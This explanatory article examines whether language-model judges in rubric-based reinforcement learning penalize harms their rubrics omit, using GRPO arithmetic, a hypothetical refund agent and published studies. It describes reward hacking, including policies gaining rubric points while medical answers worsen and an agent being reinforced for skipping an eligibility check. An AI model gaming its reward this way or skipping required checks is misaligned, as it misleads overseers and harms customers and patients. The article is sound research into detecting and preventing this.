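# Do language-model judges penalize harms their rubric does not mention?

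## What is a language-model judge, and what can its rubric leave out?

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to score or compare another model's outputs. A simple program can check code against a test suite or a sum against a known result, but developers use judges for outputs that no such program can check, such as a medical explanation or a reply to an angry customer. Wolfe lists the usual set-ups in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. The judge picks the better of two responses or scores a single response, say from 1 to 5, and in either case the developer may add a reference answer for comparison.

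Developers first gave judges a general description of the task and asked for a numerical score. As they made these prompts more detailed, they began to include a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that the judge must apply, such as "the response names the correct dose". Each criterion often has a weight. The term "rubric" comes from education, where it means a scoring guide for examiners. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, likewise treats the rubric as the standard and the judge as the evaluator.

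No rubric covers everything that can go wrong. An unlisted harm is damage, rule-breaking or another serious fault that no criterion in the rubric mentions. A human examiner who noticed one would probably deduct marks anyway, but it is much less clear whether a language-model judge would. The judge's behavior matters most when its scores are used to train another model.

### From a score to a reward

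Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a typical training loop in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They collected about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 scientific ones, and had language models write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. The model being trained, called the policy, was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored them using the prompt's rubric. The training algorithm then adjusted the policy to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the process repeated with new prompts.

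The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works by comparison within the group. It takes the reward $r_i$ of each response, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If the result, called the advantage, is positive, the update makes that response more likely in future, and if it is negative, less likely.

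*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model trained with GRPO, points out that the reward sets the direction of learning. For mathematics and code, the model's developers based rewards on fixed rules and avoided neural reward models, which they had found open to reward hacking in large training runs. Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that departs from what the reward was meant to measure. According to *Graders*, OpenAI's guide to a judging feature that the company is now withdrawing, a policy that has hacked its judge gets high scores from the judge but low scores from human experts.

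Policies can learn quickly what a judge rewards. In a toy example from the AI company Thinking Machines, a policy was trained on addition using a judge with a rubric, and its test reward rose from 0.354 to 0.994 within 60 training steps. Such fast learning is less welcome when the rubric leaves out something people care about.

### A refund without the check

Suppose a customer asks a support agent for a refund. The agent is a language model that can call tools such as an order database and a payment system. It must issue the refund, tell the customer and close the ticket. The company's rules also require it to check that the order is eligible before issuing the refund. The agent does all three tasks but skips the check. The rubric for grading the agent has three equally weighted criteria, one for each task, and none for the check.

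Now suppose that the policy attempts this request four times. (Real groups are usually larger.) Each attempt leaves a trajectory, the full record of the agent's run: its steps, its tool calls, what it observed and its final reply. A judge that applies the three criteria correctly would produce these numbers:

| Run | What the agent did | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Checked eligibility, issued the refund, told the customer, closed the ticket | 1 | +0.90 |
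| B | Skipped the check, issued the refund, told the customer, closed the ticket | 1 | +0.90 |
| C | Checked eligibility, issued the refund, told the customer, left the ticket open | 0.67 | −0.30 |
| D | Checked eligibility, told the customer, never paid, left the ticket open | 0.33 | −1.51 |

Training reinforces run B exactly as much as run A, and it discourages run C, in which the agent followed the company's rule but forgot a piece of housekeeping. Running the check takes an extra step and adds no reward, so training does not reinforce it.

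More practice on easy requests would not help. Once every run in a group completes the three tasks, every score is 1 and every advantage is zero, whether or not the agent ran the check. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) notes that a group with identical rewards contributes nothing to the update. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) says that rewards under GRPO should therefore differ whenever the responses differ in quality, which the refund rubric does not ensure.

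However, even a mild deduction for an unlisted harm can have a large effect when the other scores in the group are equal. Suppose three runs score 1 and the run without the check scores 0.9. Its advantage is −1.73, the same as if it had scored 0, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. The same deduction has little effect when the other scores differ. If run B in the mixed group above loses 0.1, its advantage is still about +0.68, far ahead of run C's.

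The judge answered its three questions correctly. Judges do also misapply criteria, but that is a separate problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared candidate judges with a panel of three stronger models and found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical criteria and 19.8% on scientific ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, a larger judge, the figures were 4.8% and 5.5%. A better judge makes fewer of these errors, but it does not supply criteria missing from the rubric. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training rewards, therefore treats the rubric as a separate source of error.

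### What it takes for an unlisted harm to cost reward

For the skipped check to lower the agent's reward, three conditions must hold together:

1. **Evidence:** the evidence of the fault reaches the judge.
2. **Recognition:** the judge recognises it as a fault.
3. **Format:** the scoring format lets that recognition change the number.

Later sections check these conditions against experiments. Each condition can fail on its own, so even if a study finds that judges spot a fault when asked about it, the fault might still go unpenalized in training.

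A judge works from what the developer puts in its prompt. In OpenAI's system, the developer writes the prompt as a template, and the policy's final text and tool calls go in separate slots. If the template includes only the text slot, the judge might get, for example, a polite message about a refund but no record of the tool calls that led to it.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests a case close to the refund example. Its simulated support desk has a payment tool that, like a real one, will pay out on an order whose eligibility nobody has checked. Mohammadi took correct runs, introduced a single fault into each and replayed them. For four of the six types of fault, the final reply stayed identical, character for character. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching correct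 runs just as often, and in all 151 pairs available for comparison it gave both runs the same verdict with the same reasons, because its input was the same. The judge was therefore not detecting the faults, even partially. A detection rate means little without the rate at which the judge flags correct runs.

A judge can miss a fault even when its prompt includes the whole trajectory. A skipped step is especially hard to notice because the judge has to know that the step was expected. Mohammadi gave the judges the full trajectory, the company's written procedure and an instruction to check each step. A model with 14 billion parameters caught every skipped check and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. With the same inputs, a model with 8 billion parameters flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all of the correct ones, so it failed to distinguish between them. Both were small open models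 from 2024, so the results are little guide to how well the best current judges can do.

The judge that produced the good result was also given the rule, so the result is weak evidence about harms that nobody listed. Without the procedure, a judge would have to infer from general knowledge that shops check eligibility before they pay. That seems feasible for refunds, but it is close to impossible for a rule that exists only in one company's handbook.

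Even a judge that notices a harm may have no way to reflect it in the score if the rubric doesn't mention it. Under per-criterion scoring, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a fixed formula adds them up. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the judge receives the user's question, the response and a single criterion at a time. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) restricts the judge further, to a single token, and computes the score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If the criterion is whether the agent closed the ticket, the correct answer for run B is yes, whatever else the agent did.

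Mahmoud and colleagues gave the judge all the criteria in one call and asked it to explain each verdict. The judge could then write that the agent had skipped the check, but the explanation does not count toward the sum. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns of this kind of mismatch: when a rubric misses an important requirement, the reward can mislead even though the written feedback is fluent. The main alternative is whole-rubric scoring, in which the judge reads all the criteria and gives one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies under both formats. An overall score lets the judge deduct points for an unlisted harm, but the judge may not do so.

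### Three kinds of unlisted fault

Studies of incomplete rubrics often group different kinds of fault together. For the refund agent, poor quality would include padding a reply with three paragraphs of apology or making up a payment date. Skipping the eligibility check would be broken procedure, and cancelling a stranger's order while looking for the right one would be damage to a third party.

Mahmoud and colleagues studied unlisted faults of quality, such as bloated, irrelevant or incorrect answers to medical and scientific questions. Mohammadi studied mostly faults of procedure. A judge that penalizes padding may or may not penalize a cancelled order, so results about padding should not be treated as evidence about cancelled orders.

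These categories overlap. A false statement in a medical answer is a quality fault that could also injure someone. Skipping a check may hurt nobody. At Mohammadi's support desk, an order that qualifies for a full refund gets the right amount even if the check is skipped, but when a restocking fee applies, skipping it leads to too large a refund.

The kinds of fault also differ in where the evidence appears. Padding is visible in the reply, while a skipped step shows only in the trajectory. Damage to a stranger may show in neither, if the tool that cancelled the stranger's order returned only a success message. The most serious faults can therefore be the hardest to show to a judge.

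### Why the list is never complete

Adding a fourth criterion for the eligibility check would be easy, but it is hard to know beforehand that it is needed. The same agent might pay twice, pay to the wrong card, reveal a home address in its reply, or change the order date so that an ineligible order qualifies, and someone would have to think of each of these before training began. It is fairly easy to write down what a good response should contain. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that a rubric for text can name the facts, disclaimers and formatting that belong in an answer, but cannot list every way an answer can mislead or wander off topic. Most of the weight in the rubrics they examined fell on things that should be present.

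Rubric writers do try to list faults. Gunjal and colleagues included "pitfall" criteria for common or risky errors, and also trained a policy without them. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the policy scored 0.384 without the pitfalls and 0.372 with the full rubric, so the pitfalls did not raise the score. The researchers suggest that writing useful pitfalls requires anticipating how the model will fail, and that language models do this poorly when they write rubrics. The pitfalls may also have prevented some harm that HealthBench's physicians never listed, but the score would not have reflected this because HealthBench also grades responses with rubrics.

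The way developers produce rubrics probably adds to the imbalance. Gunjal and colleagues had their rubrics written from reference answers, which show what a good answer includes but give few clues about what a bad one might do. Reference answers do improve training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that policies trained with rubrics written without them scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 when the rubrics were written from them.

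A rubric for an agent needs more criteria, because it must cover the choice of tools and the intermediate steps as well as the final reply. A rubric can also go out of date during training. *The Rules of the Game* notes that a rubric good enough for the initial policy may no longer suffice once the policy has learned to optimise against it. For example, if an agent already checks eligibility when training begins, nobody has a reason to write a criterion for it. If the habit later fades under a reward that never encouraged it, the rubric already in use will lack that criterion.

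## Can a harm that no criterion mentions lower the score?

Whether a harm that no criterion mentions can lower the score depends mostly on how the judge's verdicts are converted into a score. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with both per-criterion scoring, which they call explicit aggregation, and whole-rubric scoring, which they call implicit aggregation.

### Per-criterion scoring

Suppose a rubric has $k$ criteria with weights $w_j$. Let $c_j$ be 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion $j$, and 0 if not. The score is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

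$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

If the refund rubric gives a weight of 5 to issuing the refund, 3 to telling the customer and 2 to closing the ticket, an agent that does all three scores (5 + 3 + 2)/10 = 1.0. It gets the same score whether or not it checked eligibility first, because no criterion covers that check. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that a missing required element changes the reward by exactly the weighted contribution of its criterion. An unlisted harm has no criterion, so it doesn't change the reward.

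A more complex formula would not help, because any formula that uses only the verdicts gives two runs with the same verdicts the same score. The harm could still lower the score if it changed a verdict, for instance if a judge marked "issued the refund" as unmet because of the skipped check. Under the rubric that would be an error, though perhaps a desirable one. The next section examines how much unmentioned harms affect judges' scores in this way.

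### Whole-rubric scoring

In the whole-rubric version, Gunjal and colleagues had the judge return one rating from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. This format lets the judge deduct points for a skipped check, but the instructions may discourage it. The prompt asked for a rating of overall quality "based on how well it satisfies the rubrics", which can be read two ways. A judge that considers only the rubric would give the rule-breaking refund run a 10, while one that gives more weight to "overall quality" might give it a 6.

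Whole-rubric scoring produced the better policies. With rubrics written by GPT-4o, they scored 0.319 on HealthBench, compared with 0.298 under per-criterion scoring. With rubrics written by o3-mini, they scored 0.311, compared with 0.256. A judge with no rubric produced a policy that scored 0.249. Whole-rubric scoring also did better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, but scores there varied by 0.02 to 0.04 between repeated runs. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a judge balances the criteria for each question better than fixed, hand-set weights do, but acknowledge that the fixed formula gives developers more transparency and control.

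This comparison says little about unlisted harms, since HealthBench also grades with rubrics and GPQA-Diamond checks only which option the model chose.

Other researchers defend per-criterion scoring. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that a single verdict on a whole rubric dilutes each criterion, because with ten equally weighted criteria, a difference on one has about a tenth of its full effect on the verdict and is mixed with the effects of the other nine. The single verdict also gives the policy no information about which criterion decided it. *Rubric-Grounded RL* adds that a judge's independent errors partly average out over many separate verdicts, though systematic errors do not.

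Another drawback of whole-rubric scoring is that it lets the judge consider anything the rubric doesn't mention, including things the developer would rather exclude. A judge that can deduct points for a skipped check can also add points for a warm tone or a long answer.

### If someone does list the harm

Suppose someone thinks of the eligibility check and adds a negative criterion, "the agent paid before checking eligibility", with a weight of 5. How much a violation lowers the score depends on the formula.

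HealthBench, as described in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), counts negative points in the numerator but not in the denominator. A run that earns all 10 positive points but breaks a rule worth −5 then scores (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5. Mahmoud and colleagues instead give a response credit for each negative criterion it avoids and divide by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The same run then scores 10/15, or about 0.67. Gunjal and colleagues reach the same result by phrasing their pitfall criteria positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation".

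A third approach is a veto. In *CARE* (2026), some criteria are constraints against reward hacking, and violating any of them multiplies the whole score by zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also sets the score to zero when a response fails an essential criterion.

| Scoring rule | Clean run, all tasks done | Clean run, ticket left open | Rule-breaking run, all tasks done |
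|---|---|---|---|
| No criterion for the check | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Negative points in the numerator only | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Credit for avoiding the violation | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| One violation sets the score to zero | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same effect under GRPO, the training algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. All responses in a group share the same rubric, so multiplying each score in the second row by 10, adding 5, and dividing by 15 gives the score in the third. *ViRA* (2026) proves that such a rescaling does not change GRPO's advantages.

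The equivalence fails if the developer clips negative scores to zero. Suppose the violation subtracts 8 points and an agent pays without checking, then does nothing else. It has 5 − 8 = −3 points, which clipping raises to 0, the same score as an agent that did nothing. With credit for avoidance, the rule-breaking agent scores 0.28 and the idle one 0.44. Accounts of HealthBench differ on which scores are clipped. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips the score of each response, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning* clips only the average over all conversations.

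The size of the penalty matters more than the choice between these two formulas. Gunjal and colleagues generated medical rubrics with a prompt that allowed weights of up to 5 for good features but only −1 or −2 for pitfalls. (For per-criterion training, they instead weighted criteria by category, with 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.8 for pitfalls.) With a penalty of −1, the rule-breaking refund run would score 0.9 and still beat the clean run with the open ticket, while with −2 the two would tie.

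Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, make the size of the penalty an explicit setting, $\beta$. Their score is the share of required criteria that the response meets, plus a bonus for optional ones, minus $\beta$ times the share of penalty criteria that it violates. With three required criteria and one penalty, a run that breaks no rule but misses one task scores 0.67, and a run that completes every task but breaks the rule scores $1 - \beta$. The rule-breaking run therefore scores lower only if $\beta$ exceeds one third. In their own instruction-following experiment, they set $\beta$ to zero because every criterion was required.

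A criterion with a large weight can still have little effect on the score. Some judges give a degree of confidence for each criterion instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* shows that a criterion's influence is then its weight multiplied by its "reward gain", the gap between the judge's average scores for responses that meet the criterion and for those that do not. The gain varied widely between criteria when the judge was Mistral-7B, a small open model. A skipped check is hard to verify, so a judge might well be unsure about it. If the gain on the criterion covering it were only a third of the gain on the others, its weight of 5 would act like 1.7, and the rule-breaking run would score 0.83, again beating the clean run's 0.8.

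### What the scores do in training

Suppose the policy attempts the request four times and is graded with the earlier rubric, which has no negative criterion. Two runs check eligibility but leave the ticket open, and each scores 0.8. The other two skip the check, finish all three tasks and score 1.0. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the runs that check eligibility get an advantage of −1, and the runs that break the rule by skipping the check get +1. Training then makes skipping the check more likely.

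A whole-rubric judge that otherwise agreed with the formula would have to deduct more than 0.2 from each rule-breaking run to reverse this. On a ten-point scale, that means two or three points, depending on how the developer rescales the ratings. A smaller deduction has no effect on the advantages. If the judge takes off 0.19, the rule-breaking runs score 0.81 and keep their full advantage of +1, but if it takes off 0.21, they score 0.79 and get −1.

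The switch is this abrupt because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that this division also amplifies noise when the rewards are close together. Dr. GRPO, one of the variants compared in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), omits the division. The rule-breaking runs would then have an advantage of +0.1 with no deduction and +0.005 after a deduction of 0.19, so the deduction would remove most of the reinforcement even though it is too small to make the advantage negative.

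With the negative criterion in place, the two weighted formulas and the veto all give the clean runs +1 and the rule-breaking runs −1, because dividing by the standard deviation again cancels the size of the gap. The veto can change the ranking in a more varied group, such as a complete clean run (1.0), a clean run with the ticket left open (0.8), a complete rule-breaking run (0.5) and a run that only told the customer about a refund it never made (0.3). Without the veto, the rule-breaking run gets −0.56 and the last run −1.30, so training discourages the false refund claim more than the rule-breaking. With the veto, the rule-breaking run gets −1.33 and the last run −0.57, which reverses the order.

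A veto has drawbacks too. One mistaken verdict wipes out the reward of a good run, and if every run in a group breaks the rule, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* softens its veto slightly by allowing a response to meet one essential criterion only in part, but not two. A veto, like any negative criterion, also works only on harms that somebody has listed.

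### Easy points that make up for a serious failure

With a weighted sum, an agent can offset the penalty for a violation by scoring points on other criteria. If the refund rubric also gave one point for each of ten courtesies, such as a greeting, an apology and a thank-you, its positive criteria would total 20 points. An agent that broke the rule but did all three tasks and performed every courtesy would score (20 − 5)/20 = 0.75. An agent that checked eligibility and did the three tasks but performed none of the courtesies would score 0.5.

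The sum also ignores how criteria depend on each other. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes the ordinary rubric as an unordered checklist. The agent that falsely told a customer it had made a refund still earned its 3 points for the message.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies this compensation between criteria in medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a per-criterion reward and scored it on two sets of criteria. "Coverage" was its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. "Appropriateness" was its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers had kept out of training. One of these is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

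Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. The trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both measures. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the physicians' agreement with one another (0.65).

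The paper's explanation is that a reminder to drink water may earn as much reward as a correct decision about urgency but takes far less clinical reasoning. Training a policy to maximise expected reward therefore does not favour improving on the harder criterion first.

Before training the model, the researchers tested this incentive by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Under per-criterion scoring, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its most important advice if it also gained a technical term.

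In one edit, the researchers added a recommendation for a needless, high-risk medical test, which no criterion forbade. The per-criterion reward rose by 0.3 points, less than the 1.1 points it gained from a harmless paraphrase. The whole-rubric score fell by 4.5 points, so the whole-rubric judge penalized a potentially dangerous suggestion that its rubric never mentioned. But the average deduction was less than half a step on the judge's ten-point scale, and the refund example would need a deduction of more than 20 points out of 100. Such a small deduction could decide between otherwise equal answers, but meeting a few easy criteria would outweigh it.

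### Scoring criteria in groups

Response length does not seem to explain much of the fall in appropriateness. When the researchers halved the length limit, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness barely moved, reaching 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight from duplicates and formatting left it at 25.3. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model brought it back to 49.3, but only by stopping most of the learning, and coverage fell to 28.4, near where it started.

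Changing how the verdicts became a score helped more. The researchers' own remedy, ProRubric, sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for each question into two to five "protocol-level" groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision, such as ruling out emergencies and choosing where to send the patient. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{g} W_g \prod_{i \in g} q_i}{\sum_{g} W_g}$$

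Here $g$ runs over the groups, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not. The group's weight $W_g$ is the sum of the absolute values of its criteria's weights. If a group has three equally weighted criteria and the policy meets each of the first two only one time in ten, independently, then learning to always meet the third raises the expected score by about a hundredth of the group's weight, compared with a third under a plain sum. In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and the judge gives one verdict on it.

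| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Per-criterion weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole-rubric score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Whole-rubric scoring did as well as ProRubric here without any rewriting, and slightly better at the larger 8B size (47.6 to 45.8). A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group did about as well as the strict one, so the all-or-nothing rule seems less important than avoiding a separate reward for each criterion. On science questions, however, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of an 11.2-point loss on a similar measure, while neither whole-rubric scoring nor word-for-word grouping recovered more than 3.2. In writing tasks, the ordinary weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, which the researchers could not fully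 explain.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents these results as a correction to Mahmoud and colleagues, who had seen a similar decline and blamed it on rubrics that omit important faults. The results are consistent with both explanations. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the medical policy lost. Keeping the weighted sum and adding one general criterion, requiring the answer to stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 points. ProRubric with that extra criterion reached 43.1, still well below the untrained model. The added criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, so some of its gain was to be expected.

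Grouping criteria does not by itself penalize a harm that no criterion mentions. If the refund and the message to the customer form one group with a weight of 8, and the ticket forms another with a weight of 2, the rule-breaking run still scores 1.0. ProRubric therefore ends each group's description with a failure clause, a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. Adding "fails if the agent pays before it knows that the order qualifies" to the first group would cut the run's score to 0.2. In the medical audit, ProRubric's reward fell by 5.8 points when an answer recommended the needless test, compared with 1.4 for grouping alone. A language model wrote the clauses separately for each question before training, so they can catch only the kinds of failure it described.

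## How far do judges' scores depend on things the rubric does not name?

The whole-rubric judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* took a few points off for a needless medical test that its rubric never mentioned, but that is one result for one harm. Whether to expect the same elsewhere depends partly on how much of a judge's score comes from outside the rubric, and how much of that is a response to harm.

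Suppose a user asks how to clean a shower. The reply is clear, complete and friendly, and it recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas. The rubric covers only clarity, completeness and tone. A judge that uses only the rubric would give this reply full marks.

### Schematic adherence

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how closely judges' overall verdicts follow their own criterion scores. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. For each query, the judge compared a model's response with one from a fixed baseline model. It scored the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale. The researchers regressed the overall verdict on the criterion scores:

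$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict in comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the judge's score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is the weight that the regression infers for that criterion, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the criteria leave unexplained. A second version added squares and products of the criterion scores, in case a judge combined them in a more complicated way. Schematic adherence is the higher $R^2$ of the two versions, where

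$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

and $\hat{o}_i$ is the verdict that the regression predicts. A value of 1 means that anyone could compute the judge's verdicts from its criterion scores, and a value of 0 means that the criterion scores are no help in predicting them.

| Judge | Schematic adherence ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 |
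| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

An $R^2$ of 0.10 means that the regression leaves 90% of the variance in a judge's verdicts unexplained. Some of this is noise rather than influence from outside the rubric, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same pair in two runs. Some comes from features such as formatting. A real concern that the rubric omits, such as toxic gas, would also be part of the unexplained variance, and the regression cannot separate it from the rest.

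Another result suggests that much of the unexplained variance is noise. When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into a ranking of models, $R^2$ rose to 0.998. They take this as a sign that the ranking method hides uncertainty, but $R^2$ would also rise if random noise averaged out over hundreds of queries.

A high $R^2$ doesn't prove that a judge ignores unlisted harms, either, because schematic adherence measures only whether the judge's scores fit together. Suppose the toxic gas leads a judge to take one point off clarity, completeness, tone and the overall verdict. If the overall verdict is always the average of the other three scores, $R^2$ is exactly 1, even though the harm lowered every score.

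Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, ran each judge five times to measure its random variation, and separately reworded and reformatted responses to measure its sensitivity to presentation. They still treat the variation in scores that the criteria don't explain as bias, and set its size at $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$, which is about 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini. Their method then compresses the scores and adds random noise to limit the effect of a bias of that size. This makes sense for a developer who trusts the rubric, but if the rubric is incomplete, it would also reduce a justified deduction for the toxic gas.

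### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when a rater's impression of one trait affects the scores for others, as when a teacher who dislikes an essay's spelling also marks down its argument. An unlisted harm could therefore lower the score for a listed criterion. For example, a judge that detected the toxic gas might rate the reply as less clear than it is. Conversely, if safety were a criterion, the reply's clear and friendly writing might raise its safety score.

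Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in 12 judges that scored 977 Portuguese exam essays on five competencies. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so the scores would correlate even without halo. (The same caution applies to Feuer et al. (2025), where most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93.) Sunkavalli therefore fitted a model that predicts each score from essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty, then checked whether the leftover errors correlated across competencies. The average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 depending on the judge.

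At first this looked worse than the average of 0.15 for trained human raters, but those raters had scored English essays on different traits. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits, and analyzed all the scores together. In that analysis, the median judge had less halo than either human rater. The judge had 0.19 on one set of essays, where the humans had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on the other, where the humans had 0.53 and 0.59. The humans' halo values had previously been between 0.00 and 0.26, and they rose only because the analysis now included the judges, since the human scores were unchanged. Sunkavalli warns that halo values are therefore not comparable between studies that use different essays or calibrations, and leaves open whether judges show more halo than people do.

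Halo also depends on how the developer calls the judge. When Sunkavalli asked six cheaper judges about each competency in a separate call, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. Separate calls give cleaner criterion scores, but they probably also weaken the main way an unlisted harm could lower those scores. It is hard to say by how much, because none of the essays contained a deliberately inserted harm.

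### The judge's own standards

Two judges with the same rubric can give very different scores to the same text. On the Portuguese essays, the harshest and most lenient judges in Sunkavalli's study differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although all 12 judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had 10 reasoning models decide whether answers to 600 questions were accurate. More detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching to another model changed it by up to 56.1 points, but the judges' accuracy rarely changed much.

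These differences matter less in training than they might seem to. Under GRPO, taking 100 points off every response has no effect, because the method subtracts the group's mean score. The effect on training depends on whether the judge treats the dangerous reply differently from the safe replies to the same prompt.

Judges differ far less when they have an answer key. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six configurations of two recent models grade answers to Taiwanese exam questions. Differences between judges explained only 0.2% of the variance in scores. Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Removing the written criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Reliability, the share of score variance that reflects real differences between answers, was 0.88 with the full rubric and 0.89 with the official answer alone.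 Removing the official answer as well lowered reliability to 0.63 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks.

The judges relied mainly on the official answer and scored more generously without any guidance. This suggests that they may not penalize harms the rubric does not list, because a judge that used its own knowledge to look for faults might be expected to find more of them. However, exam answers are wrong more often than they are dangerous, and a judge that needs the official answer to spot an error might still recognize a danger such as toxic gas without it.

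### Do judges read criteria too literally?

A judge reads a criterion literally if it applies the words as written, without the unwritten conventions that human raters use. If judges did this consistently, harms the criterion does not mention should have little effect on their scores.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, offer some evidence that judges read rubrics literally. They gave 5,003 human-labeled pairs of a text and a criterion to three inexpensive language-model judges and to Jev, a classifier that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. Seven of the nine data sets used graded scales. On all seven, the judges and Jev agreed with one another more than with the human labels, and on six they all scored lower on average than the human raters. The gap was largest for essays by English learners, where the human raters put 36.3%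 of their ratings at levels 4 and 5 and no language-model judge put more than 4.2% there.

The top level of the grammar scale was "native-like", a label that a rater who took it literally would rarely give a learner. Human raters may have interpreted it more loosely. The researchers suggest rerunning the test without that label but have not done so.

On the graded scales, the judges also repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on its most confident errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. Jev's maker warns that Jev may read scope and negation literally. The language-model judges made the same mistakes despite instructions to pay attention to both.

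Rao and Callison-Burch list several other possible causes, including shared training data, a reluctance to give top marks and disagreement among the human raters. They could not tell these apart. A second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, came close to human accuracy on the learners' essays after reading the same rubric, so the wording alone does not cause the low scores. The study also concerns how judges interpret criteria in the rubric. A judge that applies "native-like" very strictly could still take points off for a harm the rubric does not mention, such as toxic gas.

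### When the criteria point in different directions

A rubric can also leave out how to weigh its criteria against each other. If one response is more complete and the other more concise, a rubric that lists both qualities without weights does not determine a winner. A judge that picks one anyway has added its own value judgment. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls this "silent value completion" when the judge does not state the assumption it used.

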